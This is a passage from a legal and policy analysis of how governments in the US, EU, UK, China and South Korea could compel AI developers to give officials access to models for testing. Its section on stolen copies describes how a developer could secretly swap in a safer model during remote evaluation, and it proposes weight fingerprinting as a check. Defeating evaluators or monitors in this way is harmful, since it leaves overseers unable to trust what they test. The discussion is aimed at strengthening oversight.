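| How does the law protect secrets? | Duty of professional secrecy | Limits on what Ofcom may disclose | Officials must keep secrets | General duty on investigators not to disclose |
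| What does refusal cost? | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily payments in some cases | £18 million or 10% of revenue; possible prosecution | No launch, suspension, or penalties under other laws | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
| Who reviews it? | Court of Justice of the EU | Courts; a tribunal hears appeals against penalties | Administrative review and courts | Administrative review and courts |

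Compulsory testing by officials is best documented in China. A company there cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public until the chatbot has passed the test, so officials can get access without fining anyone. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA a similar advantage, but the NSA would check whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks, while the Chinese test mainly covers what a chatbot says in public.

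The Commission's use of X's APIs falls between testing a system and exchanging documents about it. Officials could collect their own evidence of what the platform did, but they observed a live service and did not experiment on the recommender system. Ofcom's power to specify a test would suit an AI model better, and Parliament could extend it to developers without a new procedure. The dealings described above between Ofcom and AI companies have so far consisted of questions, documents and fines.

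South Korea's government also normally receives written reports, in which developers above the threshold give their own safety results. British officials know far more about the most advanced models than they would learn from a reporting duty like South Korea's, because developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test versions of these models that lack safeguards.

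## Legal and practical limits on compulsion

A developer can challenge a demand for access in court, and a government that wins may still lack the means to use what it gets. Both problems depend heavily on the kind of access demanded. Officials might order a company to give a government agency a copy of its model weights, or to let them question a helpful-only version through an API for 30 days while the weights stay on the company's servers. No American or European court is known to have ruled on either kind of order, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other businesses.

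### Warrants and inspections in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A developer would argue that its unreleased model is private property and that officials who examine it without consent are conducting a search, which normally requires a warrant. On that view, Congress cannot let an agency demand a model without one.

The best precedent for a developer resisting access is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In 1975 a workplace-safety inspector asked to see the staff areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant and nobody had complained about the firm. The Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but it made such warrants easy to get. The inspector only had to show that his agency had chosen the firm under reasonable general standards, even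 if he had no evidence of a breach, and a judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner first.

Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on request, and an operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because operators had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It added that a simple subpoena, which the operator could contest, would have been enough.

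Congress could satisfy the Fourth Amendment by letting a developer contest an access order before any penalty applies. This would cause a delay, during which the developer could alter the model. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar concern about hotel registers by noting that police could guard a register until the hearing. For a model, a judge could order the company to preserve the exact version that officials want to test.

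The government might avoid even this step if AI counted as a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. The U.S. Supreme Court has put only four industries in this group: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. A new industry can qualify. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard although the state's rules for such businesses were fairly recent. It had already explained in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a stone quarry, that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is rather than how old it is.

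AI developers do not meet that test at present. Federal law requires no licence to train or sell a model, and the state laws on advanced models mostly ask for documents. In the hotel case, the Court stressed that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous and refused to expand a narrow exception. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as restricting earlier rulings on closely regulated industries. The government could reply that a model able to help someone make a virus is more like a firearm than a hotel.

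Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections without a warrant must serve a substantial public interest, be necessary to the regulation, and follow rules predictable and consistent enough to substitute for a warrant. The American AI Security Act would meet the last requirement fairly well, because the NSA would examine every covered model before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which the Energy Department would request material from companies, would leave officials more freedom to single out a company.

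The API order resembles an ordinary inspection because it ends after 30 days and a judge can limit it to the danger officials are investigating. The weights order is harder to defend because officials would keep a copy of the whole model, including abilities unrelated to their inquiry. A judge would probably want to know why testing on the company's servers was not enough.

Customers may also have privacy rights. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that people who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy when they store or process it on a cloud company's computers. An order that opened a developer's servers could expose customers' conversations, but access through an API set up for testing need not.

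Officials also cannot use an inspection to get around the stricter rules for criminal cases. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Prosecutors investigating a developer for a crime, as Florida prosecutors are, would need criminal process. The Fourth Amendment mainly determines the procedure a safety agency must follow and seldom prevents testing altogether.

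### Trade secrets as property

Developers depend heavily on secrecy to protect their models. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that American copyright requires. Patents rarely cover the improvements in data and know-how that drive progress. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while the owner keeps it secret.

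The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, decided in 1984, the Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. The pesticide maker Monsanto had sent test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its products, and it objected when the agency wanted to publish the data and use them to assess competitors' applications. The result depended on what the law had said when Monsanto sent them:

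- Before October 1972 the law promised no secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless the company received adequate compensation.
- From October 1978 the law stated how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway, so it could not complain.

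A developer ordered to hand over its weights would argue that they are valuable because nobody else has them, so a compulsory copy takes that value. But the weights stay secret if the agency keeps the copy to itself. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the owner of a trade secret loses its value when the secret is disclosed or others are allowed to use it. A developer that accepts testing as a condition of selling its model is also in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, when the company submitted data to sell its pesticides knowing that the law allowed the government to use and disclose it. The Court reasoned similarly in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). It held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings.

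An order for API access gives the developer only a weak claim, though Musser notes that an outsider can copy a model's behaviour through distillation, so an agency that did this with its test results could be using the developer's trade secret. The claim over weights is stronger, especially if an agency passed its copy to a contractor or let the armed forces run it for their own work. It is also stronger where the order is not tied to permission to sell the model, as with a demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

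A successful claim usually brings compensation but does not stop the order. Courts will not normally block a federal taking that Congress has authorised if the owner can sue for compensation. State laws are more vulnerable to being struck down. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and provided no way to compensate them. He recommends that lawmakers provide arbitration, as Congress did for pesticides, and suggests that they might avoid promising secrecy at all. Making no such promise would protect the government in court but give developers a good reason to resist handing anything over.

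In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general and abstract. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November.

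If xAI loses its challenge to AB 2013, the ruling would help governments defend compelled access to models only up to a point. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, observes that disclosure to a regulator might meet some of the public interest with less harm than publication, which makes access by officials easier to defend than AB 2013. But he also thinks the summary that AB 2013 requires is unlikely to reveal a real secret. The same cannot be said of model weights, so a developer suing over them could easily identify what it stood to lose.

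### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and xAI argues that AB 2013 compels companies to speak. IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* reports that industry groups have used this argument successfully against some other disclosure laws. It also describes a Center for Investigative Reporting brief that relies on the rule that governments may require companies to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), about another brief in the case, defends the law by arguing that a few companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

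The compelled-speech argument has less force against an access order, because the developer need not tell the public anything. A company could argue that its software is expression, as American courts have accepted for some computer code. But nobody would mistake a model's answer to a virology question in a closed test for the company's opinion, and handing over model weights is no more a statement than handing over documents under a subpoena.

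An order to build something new is more open to legal challenge than an order to hand over something that already exists. If officials ordered a developer with no helpful-only version of its model to train one, its engineers would have to create a model that behaves in a way the company has rejected. Apple made a comparable objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring it to write software to get past the security of an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never settled the point. On this argument, an order for API access to a helpful-only model that a developer must first train could be more intrusive than an order for its existing weights, which it can copy without building anything.

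Demands for written reports carry a related risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that X would probably succeed in challenging a California law that made social networks report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An agency takes less legal risk by asking a developer how often its model gave a false answer in a named test than by asking whether the model's political answers are fair.

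### What a provider could challenge in Europe

A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the provider must request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. This is easier to show when the decision requires a copy of the weights, because a leak cannot be undone, than when it requires a month of API access.

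The judge can also change the conditions of access and let the investigation continue. In 2020 Facebook challenged a Commission demand for many internal documents in a competition case. About three months later, the president of the General Court ruled that officials could see documents containing sensitive personal data only in a virtual data room, with Facebook's lawyers present. A provider ordered to deliver weights could ask for something similar, such as testing on its own servers.

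The provider would mainly argue that the demand is disproportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, and it protects business premises and communications from arbitrary intrusion. Officials may limit these rights only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim. The provider would say that taking the weights is unnecessary if the Commission could answer its question through an API.

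The Commission could argue that it cannot know in advance which evidence will matter. EU judges have accepted this in competition cases, where they ask whether officials could reasonably suppose that the information would help the investigation. They are stricter about the reasons the Commission gives for its requests. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled demands for information that the Commission had sent to cement companies, because the Commission had given vague reasons for very extensive questions. A decision ordering access to a model would risk annulment on the same ground if it cited only "systemic risk".

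Business secrecy is a weaker objection, since a company cannot withhold a secret from the Commission merely because it is valuable. In its 1986 *AKZO* judgment, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must hear a company, and give it time to go to court, before showing its business secrets to a complainant. Outside experts who work for the Commission under a duty of confidence are in a different position from a complainant, but a provider could use the judgment to stop officials from sharing its results with a competitor.

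A provider could also gain little from the right not to incriminate itself. In the leading case, *Orkem* (1989), the Commission was investigating a French chemical company for its part in a plastics cartel. The Court held that a company must answer factual questions and produce existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach. However, the Commission may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting the breach, because the Commission has to prove it.

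*Orkem* limits requests for information more than access decisions. The Commission could ask Halden, a hypothetical provider, which virology tests it ran and on what dates, but could not make it explain why its tests fell short of its legal duties. Access decisions are less restricted because the weights exist independently of Halden's will, and the model's answers in a test are evidence about a product rather than an admission by the company. American companies have even less protection, since the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination covers only individuals.

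| Objection to an access decision | What the provider would have to show | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Act does not cover the model | That the company has not placed it on the EU market | Strong for a separate, unreleased model; weak for another version of one on sale |
| The Commission already has enough information | That its replies under Article 91 settled the question | Moderate, and only on the compliance ground |
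| The reasons are inadequate | That it cannot tell from the decision what officials are investigating or why they need this access | Strong if the reasons are vague |
| The access is too deep | That a less intrusive method would work as well | Moderate for weights, weak for an API |
| Secrets would be at risk | That a particular expert or arrangement is insecure | Likelier to change the conditions than to stop the test |
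| The company would incriminate itself | That officials are forcing it to admit a breach | Weak for tests, stronger for questions |

A final judgment may take years, by which time the evaluation will be over. If the provider wins, the Commission should not be able to use the results against it, but its officials will still know what they found.

### Copies that somebody could steal

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Each government that receives the weights adds another place they could be stolen from. The files are also easy to move, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

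The NSA, which would review models under the American AI Security Act, has lost dangerous material before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals.

This objection is very strong against transferring weights but much weaker against access in general. If officials test the model on the developer's servers, remotely or on site, no second copy exists and the developer can limit how much data leaves the building. Remote access still needs good security, because a thief who took over the evaluators' accounts could use a model without safeguards until somebody noticed.

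If the model stays with the developer, the company could also connect officials to a safer version than the one they asked for. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that small auditing networks that saw only final outputs could not detect substituted answers. Officials could have the company record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes. Evaluators on site could then check that the model answering their questions has the same fingerprint. Remote evaluators would have to rely on the company's word or on special hardware.

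### Providers out of reach or ready to leave

A government can enforce an access power only against a company with something to lose in its territory. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but officials had not inspected the product.

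Companies with more customers at stake have usually negotiated. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, then restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. DeepSeek did much the same in South Korea. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. These disputes mostly concerned personal data, and none required a company to expose its model weights, its most valuable secret, so they may understate how readily a developer would leave a market to protect them.

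A developer's threat to withdraw is most credible against a small market, since few developers could give up the United States or the whole EU. The threat is also more credible when a government demands deeper access, since handing over weights burdens a developer far more than a month of API testing. If several governments accepted the same evaluation, a developer would gain less by leaving any one of their markets.

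Withdrawal also leaves much of the danger in place. Hackers abroad can use a model to attack a country where the developer does not sell it, and a published model stays available on other people's computers. A government that drives a developer away loses its best chance to examine the model.

### Officials who cannot use what they obtain

Critics of deep access can accept that officials have a right to it but question whether they could use it. Loading the two-terabyte model into memory would take 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take more. Officials would also need the developer's software and people who can interpret a model's activations. The EU's AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 people in July, could not do this for many companies at once.

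Agencies that lack the hardware to run a model can test it on the developer's computers, provided the law makes the developer supply the computing power. Outside experts can fill some gaps in an agency's skills, but many people who know how to study advanced models work for the companies that make them. Testing through an API is much less demanding because evaluators can prepare questions in advance and reuse them on the next model. Most agencies therefore have good reason to begin with an API and ask for internal access only when they have a specific question and someone able to answer it.

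### Would developers become less candid?

Opponents of compulsion argue that a company under legal threat will have its lawyers check everything it tells officials, because anything it volunteers may become evidence against it. Officials would then have the right to test models but would lose the company's advice on where to look.

Aviation offers some support for this. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots to report safety problems, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports the next year. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days can normally avoid a penalty. The scheme has collected well over a million reports.

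Denmark's experience suggests that punishment discourages candour more than compulsion does. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but promised them confidentiality and protection from penalties. Reports to Naviair, the air traffic control company, rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the next. This before-and-after count covers one organisation and has no comparison group. Controllers reporting their own slips also have less to lose than a company with a model worth billions. Still, a rise that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that a legal duty to report makes people hide things.

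American workplace inspections provide better evidence on companies. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 California workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more. Employers are unlikely to have produced this result by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, because costly claims fell as well as cheap ones, and serious injuries are much harder to hide. The study did not measure how frank companies were with officials, so it shows only that compulsory inspection need not lead companies to keep problems out of their records.

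American nuclear regulators get information through both voluntary and compulsory channels. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up the private Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute gave its reports to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stayed confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission refuse to publish them, partly because officials might otherwise stop receiving such information. The commission also has its own inspectors at every operating plant. The case shows that officials valued the voluntary reports even though they could demand information by law, but it does not show how much franker those reports were.

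A company that cooperates with its regulator can still mislead it to protect a product launch. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the aircraft's flight-control software.

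The candour argument therefore supports limiting how officials use what companies volunteer, but it is a poor reason to give up the power to test. CAISI's apparent part in the order against Anthropic's models has already given developers reason to worry. A law could bar officials from fining a company for problems it reports promptly and fixes. It should still let them restrict the model, because officials who learn of a serious danger need to be able to stop a release.
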